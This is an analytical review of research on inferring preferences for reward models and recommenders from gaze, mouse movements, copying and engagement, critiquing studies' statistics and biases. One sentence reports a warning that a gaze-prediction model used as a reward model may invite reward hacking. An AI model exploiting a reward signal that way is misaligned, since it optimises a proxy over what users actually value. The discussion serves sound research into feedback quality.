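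The very small p-values (below one in a hundred million for dwell time) are also misleading, because the models account for differences between readers and between the chatbots that wrote the texts, but not between individual texts. When a dozen students read the same winning text slowly, the models count this as almost a dozen separate pieces of evidence that slow reading goes with winning. With only 39 texts, a few unusual ones could strongly influence the results.

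On held-out data, the three gaze measures together explained 8.2% of the variation in MT-Bench scores, the improbability measure explained 9.2%, and all four combined explained 12.5%. Gaze seems to improve the prediction, but the paper does not report keeping each text in only the training data or only the test data, so the models may have been tested on texts also used in training.

#### Predicting the students' own choices

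He and colleagues also trained a small reward model to predict which texts the students themselves preferred. The basic version used a language model's numerical representation of each text and the improbability measure. On pairs where a student had a strong preference, it predicted the student's choice correctly 60.1% of the time. Adding dwell time per pixel and total fixation time raised this to 63.9% (p = 0.046).

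Strong preferences made up about 30% of the data, or roughly 146 pairs, so the gain is five or six more correct predictions. It came from the best of four combinations of gaze measures, though all four improved on the basic version. When the researchers included weak preferences and ties, adding gaze data raised accuracy only from 50.5% to 51.7%. Gaze therefore helped most when students had clear opinions, which is also when a developer has the least reason to doubt a label.

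### Webcams and mouse pointers

Chang and colleagues collected their dataset, IFLLM, under conditions closer to ordinary chatbot use. Their 59 crowdworkers picked Wikipedia topics they wanted to learn about and asked at least three questions about each. For 695 of the questions, two language models answered side by side, and the worker had to say which answer was better before asking the next question. A webcam recorded the workers' gaze, and the page recorded their mouse movements.

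The researchers turned each recording into well over 100 numbers, called features, such as the time spent on the left-hand answer and the furthest character reached in the right-hand one. They trained a random forest, which combines the outputs of many small decision trees, to predict the worker's choice from these features and the lengths of the question and answers.

| Information used | Model | Accuracy |
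|---|---|---|
| Text only | Claude Sonnet 4.6, without training | 53.0% |
| Text only | ModernBERT, a small language model | 55.5% |
| Text and 50 selected features | ModernBERT | 59.0% |
| All features | Random forest | 60.7% |
| Selected features without mouse | Random forest | 60.9% |
| Selected features without gaze | Random forest | 62.7% |
| All 50 selected features | Random forest | 64.2% |

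Scores from text alone were low because the task was hard. The answers came from capable models and rarely contained errors that someone new to the topic would notice, so workers often had little reason to prefer one over another. The paper's main result is that scores rose from about 55% to 64% when the predictions used gaze and mouse movements.

#### Choosing features with the test data

The researchers first trained a random forest on all the data and kept the 50 features it relied on most. They then used five-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into five parts and, for each part, trains a model on the other four and tests it on that part. The test part is supposed to be new to the model, but the choices in every test part had already influenced which features the model could use.

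Suppose the features were replaced with 100 coins, each tossed once for every pair, with heads predicting the left answer. Each coin would be right about 50% of the time, but with 695 pairs the best of the 100 would probably be right nearly 55% of the time by chance. If someone picked that coin using all the data and tested it on the same pairs, it would look about as good as the text-only models, but on new pairs it would drop back to about 50%.

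The random forest that used every feature did not have this advantage, and it reached 60.7%. The features may predict preferences somewhat better than that, because removing useless ones can improve a model. To find out, the researchers would need to reselect the 50 features in each round, using only the four training parts. The results without gaze and without mouse have the same problem as the 64.2% result, because they draw on the same selected features.

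#### Sampling error and repeated workers

Even without that problem, 695 pairs leave a lot of room for chance. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.642 × 0.358 / 695) ≈ 3.6 percentage points

so an observed accuracy of 64.2% is compatible with anything from about 61% to 68%. The same margin around the unselected result gives roughly 57% to 64%. The formula also assumes that the pairs are independent. In fact, 27 people did 80% of the tasks in the study, and each conversation supplied several questions, so the real uncertainty is larger.

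The paper does not describe keeping each worker's data entirely in either the training or the test set. A few people did most of the work, so a random split would nearly always put the same workers in both sets, and often different questions from the same conversation. The two chatbots stayed the same throughout a conversation, so someone who preferred one of them at the first question probably often preferred it at the second. A model could do well partly by learning particular workers' habits.

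Some evidence counts against this. The researchers tried adding inputs to the random forest that identified the five most active workers and the chatbot that had written each answer, and neither improved its predictions. But patterns in the gaze and mouse data might still identify a worker indirectly. Testing the model only on new people, as the researchers who studied AI-generated images did, would show whether the result holds for them.

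It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from behaviour and how much from the change of model. The text-only results come from language models and the best results from a random forest, but the paper doesn't report a random forest that used only the lengths of the question and answers. The fairest comparison in the table is ModernBERT with and without the selected features. Adding them raised accuracy by 3.5 points, which is about the size of the margin of error.

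#### Movements after the decision

Some of the features cover the whole time a question was on screen, including the time workers spent recording their preference and typing the next question. A worker who has just chosen the left answer may well look back at it for something to ask about. That look would help predict the choice but, like the last glance in the image experiment, would add nothing to what the worker had already said. The paper has other versions of these features that leave out such periods, but these rely on estimates of when the periods began and ended, and the paper does not report accuracy using only those versions.

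### Is the mouse better than the eyes?

Chang and colleagues' results don't show whether gaze or mouse movements predict preferences better. They conclude that the mouse is the more valuable signal, which would be convenient because any website can record it without a camera. But accuracy was 62.7% without gaze and 60.9% without the mouse, a difference of about 12 pairs out of 695, which is well within the margin of error. The difference was even smaller (60.9% and 60.1%) on a separate set of 248 questions, in which workers compared an answer with the previous one in the conversation.

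Workers' gaze and mouse followed similar paths on long answers, because they had to put the mouse over an answer to scroll through it. On short answers the two were only weakly related, and the random forest relied more on gaze. Gaze might have predicted preferences better with a laboratory eye tracker.

According to an appendix, IFLLM's instructions encouraged workers to move the mouse to wherever they were looking, so the mouse data partly record workers deliberately tracking their own gaze. Ordinary chatbot users have no reason to do this, and many leave the pointer still while they read. A company that collected its users' mouse movements without such an instruction should expect less accurate predictions, at least for answers short enough to read without scrolling.

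### How useful is 64% accuracy?

A developer could use gaze and mouse data to guess preferences that users never state, but would need many guesses to replace one direct answer. If a guess is right with probability p and its errors are random, it carries about (2p − 1)² as much information as a direct answer about which of two evenly matched texts people prefer. At 64.2% accuracy this is 0.08, so about 12 guesses are worth one direct answer. At 60.7% it takes about 22. Implicit signals are so easy to collect that they could still be worth using, unless the errors are biased towards, say, longer answers.

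These figures also depend on having two answers to compare, whereas chatbots usually show only one. When Chang and colleagues tried to predict the scores from 1 to 5 that workers gave single answers, their model explained only about 5% of the variation. They say this is partly because workers differed in how generously they scored and rarely changed their score within a conversation.

### Going back to the preferred answer

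A larger study, *Tracing How Annotators Think* (De Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025), made sure that the mouse followed the eyes by blurring all the text on the screen except the part under the pointer. Annotators had to move the mouse along the lines to read. The study recruited 300 people online and collected judgments from three people on each of 1,000 pairs of answers. This method makes reading less natural, but earlier research had found that it detects many of the same effects as eye tracking.

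Annotators re-read something in 54% of trials. They re-read the answer they went on to choose in 38.4% of cases and the one they rejected in 25.4%. Given this 13-point gap, a developer who guessed that people prefer the answer they re-read, and picked at random when they re-read both or neither, would be right 56.5% of the time, only a little better than chance.

The last answer annotators visited was a better predictor of their choice. When they re-read anything, they finished on the answer they chose 74% of the time, close to the 76% accuracy of the last fixation in the image study. De Langis and colleagues suggest that annotators were making a final check before submitting. If so, the last visit adds little information beyond the choice itself.

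Reading behaviour may be more useful for judging how much to trust a label. Annotators were more likely to agree with others who judged the same pair when they re-read the answers, and less likely when they spent longer per word or moved between the prompt and the answers more times.

### Why longer looking can go with liking or disliking

In OASST-ETC, longer reading went with rejection. In IFLLM, time spent on an answer was among the best predictors of the choice, and Chang and colleagues report that people tended to spend more time on the answer they liked. The two findings look contradictory, but the studies measured different things. Leaving aside re-reading, the total time on an answer is

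words read × time per word

Time per word depends mostly on how difficult the text is, while the number of words read depends on whether the reader thinks it is worth continuing. For example, someone comparing two 120-word answers, one clear and one confusing, may spend more time per word on the confusing answer but read less of it.

| | Clear answer | Confusing answer |
|---|---|---|
| Words read | 120 | 60 |
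| Time per word | 0.25 seconds | 0.35 seconds |
| Total time | 30 seconds | 21 seconds |

The reader spends more time per word on the confusing answer but more total time on the clear one. If they choose the clear answer, a study that measures time per word will link longer looking with rejection, while one that measures total time will link it with preference.

Other results fit this explanation. In IFLLM, the further people read into an answer, the more likely they were to prefer it, although the effect levelled off once they had read a lot. Some of this may be a preference for long answers, since people can read further into them. GREAT used texts of about 65 words, which most students presumably read to the end, so differences in total time would depend more on difficulty than on interest. Texts with longer total fixation times tended to be the less preferred ones. However, the positive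 coefficient for dwell time per pixel does not fit the explanation.

The studies also displayed the answers differently, which could have contributed. In OASST-ETC and GREAT, people read one answer and then the other, so they could not yet know which they would prefer while reading the first. In IFLLM, both answers stayed on the screen, and people could go back to the one they liked, which would add to its total time. The labels differed too, since the IFLLM labels were the workers' own choices, while the OASST-ETC labels came from other people.

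None of these studies has tested the explanation directly, but the IFLLM recordings would allow it. They include the time spent on each answer and the furthest character reached, so researchers could calculate whether people moved more slowly through the answers they rejected. Until someone checks this, a developer who treats long dwell time as a sign of approval risks rewarding answers that are hard to read, especially short ones that people nearly always finish.

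## What distorts implicit signals?

People may look at something for a long time because they find it difficult, just as they may because they like it, so gaze is also an imperfect measure of what people like. Researchers who propose using gaze as feedback still describe it as less biased than ratings.

### Where the robustness claim comes from

Lopez-Cardona and colleagues write in the introduction to OASST-ETC that methods such as eye tracking are “more robust against cognitive biases”. Their only citation for this claim is *UniAR* by Li, He and colleagues (2023), which describes a Google model of how people respond to pictures and web pages.

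UniAR predicts where people will look in an image, in what order, and how they will rate its quality or beauty. Its predicted ratings correlated with people's actual ratings at 0.925 for photographs and 0.839 for web pages. One model can therefore learn to predict both gaze and ratings, but this doesn't show that gaze is less biased. Li and colleagues trained UniAR on 11 public datasets, each containing either attention data or ratings but not both, so they could not compare how a person looked at an image with how the same person rated it. The only bias they discuss comes from the participants, who were mostly in their twenties. They also warn that using UniAR as a reward model may lead to reward hacking.

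*Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the same laboratory as OASST-ETC, claimed that eye tracking “does not suffer from human biases”, and cited a paper by Leran Zhang and Nora Hollenstein about eye-tracking features in question-answering models. The corresponding sentence in the OASST-ETC introduction makes a weaker claim about bias and cites Zhang and Hollenstein for the fine resolution of eye tracking instead.

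To test the claim, researchers would have to push people's ratings in a known direction and check whether their gaze moves too.

### Unpleasant photographs before a painting

*Conscious vs. Preconscious Affective Priming Modulate Beauty Ratings and Gaze Patterns* (2025) reports an experiment of this kind. Students rated the beauty of AI-generated portraits, landscapes and abstract paintings from 1 to 7. Two weeks later, 52 of them saw 60 of the paintings twice in a laboratory, once after a neutral photograph and once after an unpleasant one. Twenty-two students saw each photograph for one second. The other 30 saw it for a twentieth of a second, which the researchers intended to be too short to perceive consciously. An eye tracker recorded the students' gaze during the four seconds each painting was on the screen.

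Students who saw each photograph for a full second rated paintings 0.31 points lower after an unpleasant photograph than after a neutral one. The photographs had nothing to do with the paintings, so this difference is a bias. Photographs shown more briefly had no detectable effect on ratings.

The researchers calculated five gaze measures, including the number of fixations and the total distance the eyes travelled. Unpleasant photographs had no overall effect on any of them. This is consistent with the robustness claim, but the photographs might also have no effect on a measure unrelated to preference. The paper does not report whether any of the gaze measures tracked how beautiful students found a painting. A convincing result would need a measure that tracked the original ratings and did not change when the photographs lowered the new ones.

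It is also not entirely clear that the photographs had no effect. Their effect on the numbers of fixations and saccades depended on the type of painting. According to the results section, landscapes drew more saccades than portraits after neutral photographs, but according to the discussion, they drew fewer. The gaze analyses seem to include only 48 students, so they could easily have missed a small effect.

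The students who saw each photograph for a full second then made fewer fixations and saccades, over a shorter path, than those who saw it briefly. This was true of both neutral and unpleasant photographs. The two groups did not differ detectably in how much their ratings had changed since the first session. The groups were small, so the difference in gaze may be due to chance. If it isn't, an irrelevant influence changed gaze without a detectable effect on ratings.

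Most of the earlier experiments the paper reviews measured only ratings, and their results conflict. In one, disgusted faces made people like artworks less. In another, unpleasant images shown too briefly to notice made people rate abstract art as more beautiful. The paper also cites Kaspar and König (2012) as suggesting that negative emotion can affect gaze by making people explore a picture more.

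None of this work covers side-by-side comparisons, where gaze is probably more prone to bias because it shifts towards the option people are about to choose.

### What draws the eyes apart from preference

Where a group of people looks depends heavily on what is visually prominent, an effect researchers call salience. Given only a picture, the UniAR model predicted attention maps that correlated with real ones at 0.90 for photographs, 0.88 for phone screens and 0.83 for web pages. Each real map combines several people's gaze, which hides individual differences, and the viewers were just looking around, not judging anything. The results are better evidence about how gaze is distorted than about how robust it is. A chart or a bold heading in a chatbot's answer could likewise increase dwell time because it stands out.

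Where people look also depends on their task. They scan the same picture differently when looking freely than when searching for an object such as a bowl, so UniAR's instructions specify which the viewer is doing. An annotator checking an answer for mistakes is unlikely to read it the same way as someone who just wants a recipe.

Readers tend to look longer and more often at long words. In the OASST-ETC recordings, word length correlated with first fixation duration at 0.39, with total reading time at 0.43 and with the number of fixations at 0.46. Squaring these correlations suggests that length accounts for roughly 15–21% of the variation in these measures. Earlier studies found that rarer words also usually take longer to read. A developer could predict each word's reading time from its length and rarity, and keep only the difference between the actual and predicted times. If a reader usually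 spends 0.5 seconds on words as long and rare as "arbitrage" but spends 0.7 on "arbitrage" itself, the extra 0.2 seconds might be informative. It could still reflect confusion instead of interest, and there will often be no reading time to measure, because readers in OASST-ETC skipped about half the words.

#### Left and right, short and long

Chang and colleagues found that page layout affected how their crowdworkers read. Workers focused on the opening words of the right-hand answer, but on the end of the first line and the start of the next few lines of the left-hand answer. They also read the left-hand answer faster.

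The website assigned chatbots to the two boxes at random, so neither chatbot benefits from its position over many questions. But to interpret one comparison, a developer has to know the usual gap in time between the left and right answers. If people normally spend 10% longer on the right-hand answer, equal times would be a sign of extra interest in the left one.

Answer length also affected how workers read. They reached the end of short answers quickly and then reread them, but spent more of their time near the beginning of long answers. Rereading was already a weak sign of approval in the study by De Langis and colleagues, and it may therefore partly indicate that an answer is short.

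Chang and colleagues think that mouse data predict preferences partly because readers have to scroll through long answers. The time the mouse spends over an answer therefore partly measures how much scrolling the answer needs. The same preference would produce different data on a phone or on a page that scrolls as a whole.

When workers saw only one answer on the screen, as most chatbot users do, they finished reading it early and had time to reread earlier parts. A model trained on side-by-side comparisons could misclassify this rereading as unusual interest.

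#### Differences between readers

The workers also differed greatly from one another. When Chang and colleagues grouped the gaze recordings by shape, some showed workers reading steadily to the end, others stopping partway and going back, and others barely reading the answer. Two people who like an answer equally can produce very different recordings.

Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, describe earlier work in which reading time predicted interest in news stories. But they cite Kelly and Belkin, who found that reading time did not indicate whether a document was relevant to a search, and that it varied between people and tasks. Comparing each person's reading time with their own average corrects for differences in overall reading speed, but it doesn't help if some people slow down for good answers and others for bad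 ones.

### Errors from the eye tracker

Eye trackers often place a person's gaze slightly too high or too low, so a fixation on one line of text appears to fall on the line above or below. To correct for this, Lopez-Cardona and colleagues assumed that a reader had stayed on the same line if a fixation seemed to jump to a different line and also moved to the right. They reassigned these fixations to words on the original line. This assumption is sensible for someone reading straight through, but it erases some real jumps by people who skim.

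If a webcam consistently places gaze too far to the left, it will count some looks at the right-hand answer as looks at the left-hand one. This error is a bias, so recording for longer won't correct it. Chang and colleagues used large text and required a calibration accuracy of at least 70%, which they describe as a compromise between the amount of data and its quality. They also smoothed their time measures by assuming that someone seen looking at an answer kept looking at it for the next second.

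Laboratory equipment also introduces errors. When students in the experiment by Joachims and colleagues clicked the top search result, the eye tracker had recorded them looking at it only 90.6% of the time. Hardly anyone clicks a link without looking at it, so the tracker probably missed their gaze in most of the other cases. The painting experiment excluded 13 of 65 students because of poor recordings.

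Knowing about the camera might also change how people read. Workers in IFLLM saw themselves on screen during calibration and had to keep their heads inside a green box, which could easily make someone read more carefully than usual. Joachims and colleagues told students that the study was about searching the web but didn't mention their own interest in the results page, which hid the purpose of the experiment but not the eye tracker. Neither team compared its participants with people who didn't know they were being recorded. That comparison would be nearly impossible for gaze but easy for mouse movements, though Chang and colleagues warn that companies might start to track mouse movements without consent.

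### Would a reader look the same way twice?

The direct way to measure how reliable gaze is would be to have people read the same answers again and compare the recordings. Neither OASST-ETC nor IFLLM did this, so there is no gaze figure to compare with the 68% of choices that people repeated after three days in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. The painting experiment came close, since each student saw every painting twice. However, the two viewings followed different photographs, and the paper reports only averages for each condition.

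Even a high test–retest figure for reading time could be misleading. A slow reader will probably be slow again next week, which makes reading time look reliable, but a developer needs the difference between two answers. Suppose that times on each answer have a test–retest correlation of R across readers, and that times on the two answers correlate at c because slow readers are slow on both. If the times on both answers vary equally and their errors are independent, the reliability of the difference is

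(R − c) / (1 − c)

If each reading time has a reliability of R = 0.9 and the two times have a correlation of c = 0.8, the difference between them has a reliability of only 0.5. Subtracting one time from the other removes the reader's general speed, which is the most repeatable part, and leaves the errors from both measurements.

Some indirect evidence suggests that single recordings are noisy. OASST-ETC averaged the three recordings for each answer that three people had read. The correlation between word length and total reading time was 0.49 for these answers, compared with 0.43 for all answers. Averaging would be expected to raise the correlation if it cancelled some of the noise, but the two sets of answers also differ.

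### Why people click the top result

Clicks depend heavily on what the page shows and where. Joachims and colleagues separated these influences by changing the order of Google's results. Students searched for answers to ten questions, such as who discovered the first modern antibiotic. In the main comparison, six students saw Google's normal results, five saw the top two results swapped, and five saw the whole page in reverse order. None of the students suspected any manipulation. Other people saw the results in random order and judged how relevant each one looked.

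#### Position bias

Position bias is the tendency to click a result because of where it is on the page. It occurs partly because people never see many of the lower results. In an earlier phase with normal results, the researchers checked which results students had viewed before they clicked.

| Result | Viewed before a click on the first result | Viewed before a click on the third result |
|---|---|---|
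| 1 | 90.6% | 73.9% |
| 2 | 56.8% | 82.6% |
| 3 | 30.2% | 95.7% |
| 4 | 17.3% | 47.8% |
| 5 | 8.6% | 21.7% |
| 6 | 4.3% | 8.7% |

Students who clicked the first search result had almost never seen the sixth, so a search engine that treated the missing click on the sixth as a rejection would almost always be wrong.

#### Trust bias

Joachims and colleagues found that students clicked Google's first result far more than the second, although they viewed the two about equally often. To test whether the first result was simply better, the researchers swapped the two, since a student who cared only about relevance would click the better result even in second place. They found that high-ranking links attracted extra clicks even when they were less relevant than other results the student had viewed. They called this trust bias, because people seem to rely on Google to put the best result first.

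Gaze was less affected than clicks here, as the top two results got similar numbers of looks. But for the same reason, counting looks would not have shown which of the two was better. With the paintings, too, gaze avoided a bias without clearly measuring quality.

When the researchers reversed the order of the results, students viewed more of them and clicked lower down, with the average click position moving from 2.66 to 4.03. If students had ignored position and clicked the same results as before, the average would have moved to about 8.3 on a page of ten, so the actual shift was only about a quarter as large. They also clicked less often, 0.64 times per search instead of 0.80, which suggests that some noticed that the top results were poor.

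#### Comparing a click with what the person passed over

Joachims and colleagues identified a third problem, which they called quality bias. Whether someone clicks a result also depends on how good the other results are, so a mediocre page can attract clicks when its neighbours are worse. A click therefore shows only that a result looked better than the alternatives.

The researchers' solution was to use clicks only to compare results. Someone who clicks the third result has probably seen the second and passed over it, so the click is reasonable evidence that they preferred the third. These comparisons agreed fairly well with the judges. In a follow-up, Joachims (2007) found that such comparisons also worked between results from successive versions of the same search.

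This solution is hard to apply to chatbots because a chatbot usually gives one answer. If the user doesn't copy it or click anything, there is no neighbouring answer that they chose instead.

### Estimating why someone did not copy an answer

*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses copying as its main example. People often copy a good answer to a factual question into a document, but they seldom copy anything from a casual conversation, however much they enjoyed it. A reward model that treated every uncopied answer as bad would learn to give good conversation low scores. The paper's training method, ImplicitRM, is designed for cases like this.

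The method assumes that a person copies an answer only if they like it and are in a situation where they would copy an answer they liked. If they don't copy it, the answer may be bad, they may be in a situation where they wouldn't copy any answer, or both.

Let p be the estimated probability that the answer is good, and t the estimated probability that the person would copy a good answer. Leaving out a tiny constant that the researchers add for stability, the probability that an uncopied answer is good is

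p × (1 − t) / (1 − p × t)

The numerator is the chance that the answer is good but the person doesn't copy it, and the denominator is the chance that they don't copy it for any reason. Suppose p is 0.6 for two answers, one to a factual question (t = 0.8) and one in a casual conversation (t = 0.1).

| If the person did not copy the answer, it was | Factual question | Casual conversation |
|---|---|---|
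| Good, but they wouldn't have copied anything | 23% | 57% |
| Bad, and they would have copied a good answer | 62% | 4% |
| Bad, and they wouldn't have copied anything | 15% | 38% |

Training then counts the uncopied factual answer as 23% of a good example and 77% of a bad one. The conversational answer counts as 57% good and 43% bad, so the missing copy barely changes its estimate. A copied answer counts as entirely good. One part of the model estimates p and another estimates t. At each training step, the method calculates these weights from the current estimates, holds them fixed, and adjusts both parts to fit them.

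#### How much it helped

Wang and colleagues tested ImplicitRM on three datasets with known labels. They hid most of the information and measured how well a reward model could recover it. The table shows R², the share of the variation in the true labels that each model explained.

| Dataset | Uncopied answers treated as bad | Best rival method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer (helpfulness) | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
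| UltraFeedback (overall quality) | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (severity of harm) | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Most of ImplicitRM's improvement came from no longer treating every uncopied answer as bad, a correction that many rival methods also make. The correction helped most when people rarely copied answers. On UltraFeedback, ImplicitRM's lead over the simplest method was about 0.65 when people copied 10% of the good answers and about 0.10 when they copied 90%.

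#### What the method cannot work out

The researchers prove that their method is unbiased if it estimates the group probabilities correctly, but copying data alone may not be enough for that. If people copy 48% of a certain kind of answer, p could be 0.6 and t 0.8, or the reverse. Both pairs predict the same 48%, and the training objective treats p and t symmetrically, so a developer would need other information to tell them apart, such as explicit ratings for a sample of the answers.

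The tests may not have exposed this problem because all the copying was simulated. According to the paper's appendix, the chance that a simulated person acted depended on whether the answer was truly good, and the researchers then randomly adjusted the number of copies. That chance did not depend on whether the answer was factual or conversational, so the tests left out the difference between situations that motivates the method.

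ImplicitRM also assumes that people copy only answers they like, so it corrects for good answers that people didn't copy but not for bad answers that they did. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that real users sometimes click by mistake, but trust bias would be a more serious problem because it would affect many users in the same way. If people copy a confident but wrong answer because they trust the chatbot, the method treats that answer as entirely good.

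The safety results depend on the assumption that users copy the less harmful answer. Wang and colleagues trained a chatbot with the reward model built from PKU-SafeRLHF, and it scored 0.93 for safety on a set of harmful requests, compared with 0.84 when the reward model had treated every uncopied answer as bad. In the simulation, only the less harmful answers could be copied, but a real person who asks how to get malware past antivirus software would be more likely to copy the answer that explains how.

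## When ratings and behaviour disagree, which should be believed?

Ratings and behaviour both have biases, so neither should be believed by default when they disagree. Some of the best-known disagreements are also weaker than they look.

### Paintings by people and by AI

Zhou and Kawabata (2023), in *Eyes can tell*, looked for a prejudice against AI art that people would not show in their ratings. Thirty-four Japanese students looked at 40 landscapes for 20 seconds each while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. Human artists had painted half of the landscapes and the AI image generator Disco Diffusion had made the rest, but nobody told the students this. The students then rated each painting from 0 to 100 on measures such as beauty and liking. At the end, they guessed which ones an AI had made. They guessed poorly, attributing 68% of the human paintings to people but also 57% of the AI ones.

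The students looked 331 milliseconds longer at the paintings they attributed to people, but did not rate them detectably higher. Zhou and Kawabata conclude that people have an implicit bias against AI art. The difference is only about 2% of the time the students spent looking at each painting, and the direction of cause and effect is unclear because the guesses came last. A student who happened to look at a painting for longer might have noticed convincing details and decided that a person had made it. Whether a person or an AI had really made a painting had no detectable effect on looking time.

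Cunningham, Radvansky and Brockmole (2025), in *Human creativity versus artificial intelligence*, controlled what people believed about who had made a set of pictures. They showed 92 American students 24 biblical scenes, all made with OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2. They told a random half that an AI had made the pictures, and the other half that students on a course called “Picturing the Bible” had. This time the ratings changed and gaze did not. On a seven-point scale, the average was 5.12 among students who believed the artists were human and 4.47 among those who knew about the AI, a gap of about 0.7 standard deviations. (The paper reports 0.22, which is inconsistent with its means.) None of seven gaze measures, including fixations, blinks and pupil size, differed detectably. *Judging the Machine* (Weaver, 2025), a student thesis, also found lower ratings for work labelled as AI-made,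 without a general change in gaze.

Cunningham and colleagues also compared total looking time and did not find Zhou and Kawabata's effect. The two groups differed by less than a second over all 24 pictures. But this experiment compared different people, some of whom look longer at everything, so it could have missed such a small effect. Given the spread in the data, a difference would have had to exceed about 250 milliseconds per picture to be detected, and an effect proportionally as large as Zhou and Kawabata's would have been about 200 milliseconds.

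These results might seem to favour gaze. The pictures were identical, so if the question is how good they look, the label biased the ratings and left gaze alone. But students who rated the pictures higher did not look at them in a detectably different way either, with correlations between −0.10 and 0.12. A measure that doesn't respond to liking will also escape the biases that affect liking. (The test was a weak one, because each student rated the whole set once, at the end. The researchers therefore could not check whether students looked longer at the individual pictures they preferred.)

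The effect of the label may not be a bias if the question is how much people value the pictures. Someone who cares about what an artist meant to express can reasonably think less of a picture after learning that an AI made it. *Bias against artificial intelligence in visual art* (2025) pooled 26 studies of judgements related to knowledge and meaning, and found a moderate bias against AI art.

A disagreement between gaze and ratings can also come from an insensitive rating scale. In *Comparative Designs Reveal Preferences for Human-Generated Rather Than AI-Generated art* (2025), 250 people rated art on a scale and 102 others chose between two works. The choices revealed a preference for human-made art that the scale did not reliably detect. Zhou and Kawabata's students also rated paintings one at a time, so they might have openly expressed a preference for human-made art if the researchers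 had asked them to choose.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

In early 2023, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting whether a user would engage with them, for example by replying, retweeting or lingering for at least two minutes. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared this ranking with what users said they wanted. They had 806 people install a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown them. They also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then saw both sets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

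| Outcome | Ranked tweets compared with latest tweets (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about those opponents afterwards | −0.17 |
| Reader wants tweets like this (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this (political tweets) | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments found that people spend more time on the platform when it ranks tweets by engagement, which suggests that they prefer the ranking. When asked, however, users barely prefer it overall, and they prefer the latest tweets when the subject is politics. The difference for political tweets is modest. If these answers followed a bell curve, users would still prefer a randomly chosen political tweet from the ranking to one from the latest tweets about 45% of the time.

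The evidence for this disagreement is also indirect, because the study does not show anyone lingering over a tweet and then asking not to see more like it. The extension hid the tweets while it collected them, so the researchers never saw how participants would have behaved, and the figures on time spent come from other users.

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on stated preferences, using the ten tweets each person most wanted out of the 20 or so they had judged. This feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's. It was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's opponents, and less hostile because it contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed.

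### Which preference should count?

Economists use the term "revealed preference" for the idea that people's choices show what they want. On this view, users who stay longer with the ranked feed want that feed, whatever they tell a survey. An advantage of relying on behaviour is that people have to give up time to use Twitter, whereas they give up nothing by flattering themselves in a survey.

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue that most online platforms assume that people's behaviour shows what they want, and that this assumption is often wrong. In their example, a party guest absent-mindedly eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host could conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that the host will move it out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably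 be right.

#### A user in two minds

Kleinberg and colleagues turn this example into a model in which a user browses a stream of items, such as videos. The user has an impulsive side, called system 1, and a forward-looking side, called system 2. After each item, there is a probability p that system 1 wants another, in which case the user continues without thinking. Otherwise system 2 decides whether to stay. System 2 gets an average value v from each item until it has had enough, and q is the probability after each item that it still wants more. Each item also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. For a user who decides to visit,

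expected number of items = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

expected value of the visit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − p × W / (1 − p)

In both formulas, the part containing q covers the items that system 2 wants, and the part containing p covers the items the user consumes afterwards because they can't stop. These later items bring no value but still take time. System 2 foresees this, so the user stays away if the expected value is negative.

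Suppose v is 1.5 and W is 1.

| Content | q | p | Items per visit | Value of the visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Holds system 2's interest for longer | 0.83 | 0 | 6 | 3.0 |
| Harder to stop | 0.80 | 0.50 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Much harder to stop | 0.80 | 0.70 | 7.3 | 0.2 |
| Harder still | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

A platform that measures only the length of visits can't tell whether its content has become more interesting or just harder to stop watching. Either change raises the average visit from five items to six, but the first makes the user better off and the second makes them worse off. If the platform keeps making its content harder to stop watching, visits grow longer until the user suddenly quits. Just before that point, engagement is at its highest and the visit is worth nothing to the user.

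Content that is hard to stop watching can also be more enjoyable. If enjoyment (v) rises by 0.1 whenever the difficulty of stopping (p) rises by 0.1, the user is best off when p is about 0.55, where visits last about six items and are worth 4.0. Engagement peaks at a higher p, 0.87, where visits last almost 12 items and are again worth nothing. Engagement is therefore a good guide to what benefits the user over only part of the range.

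In the model, system 2 chooses whether to visit, so that choice is a better guide than the length of the visit. Milli and colleagues describe a recommender system that applies this idea by using return visits to infer what people value on reflection. But return visits are a coarse signal. In the table, the user keeps returning while the value of a visit falls from 2.5 to 0.2.

The model shows how behaviour could mislead a well-meaning platform, but it does not show that system 2's preferences are the right ones. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that they chose to treat the long-run self's preferences as the person's "actual" ones.

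#### Neither side as the final authority

Milli and colleagues recommend balancing behaviour and stated preference rather than treating either as decisive. If people construct preferences when they need them, as Slovic argued, there may be no single stored preference for either to reveal. For example, the same person may want a short answer when skimming and a long one when asked to judge quality.

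#### Applying these views to the cases

Revealed preference is more plausible for Twitter than for the paintings, because people who spend time on Twitter give up something else they could have done. Zhou and Kawabata's students had to sit in front of each painting for 20 seconds whatever they thought of it, so they gave up nothing by looking for an extra third of a second. Their glances weren't choices in the economist's sense. The car buyer who stares at a Ferrari and buys a Honda reveals a preference by paying for the Honda.

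Serving users' considered judgement means accepting judgements one may not like. In Milli and colleagues' simulation, ranking tweets by users' stated preferences showed them fewer tweets from political opponents. In an earlier study of Facebook, by contrast, ranking by stated preference reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's own political side may be partly deliberate, in which case asking people to reflect would not remove it. They also note that users might welcome polite tweets from opponents, which may have been rare among the 20 or so tweets available.

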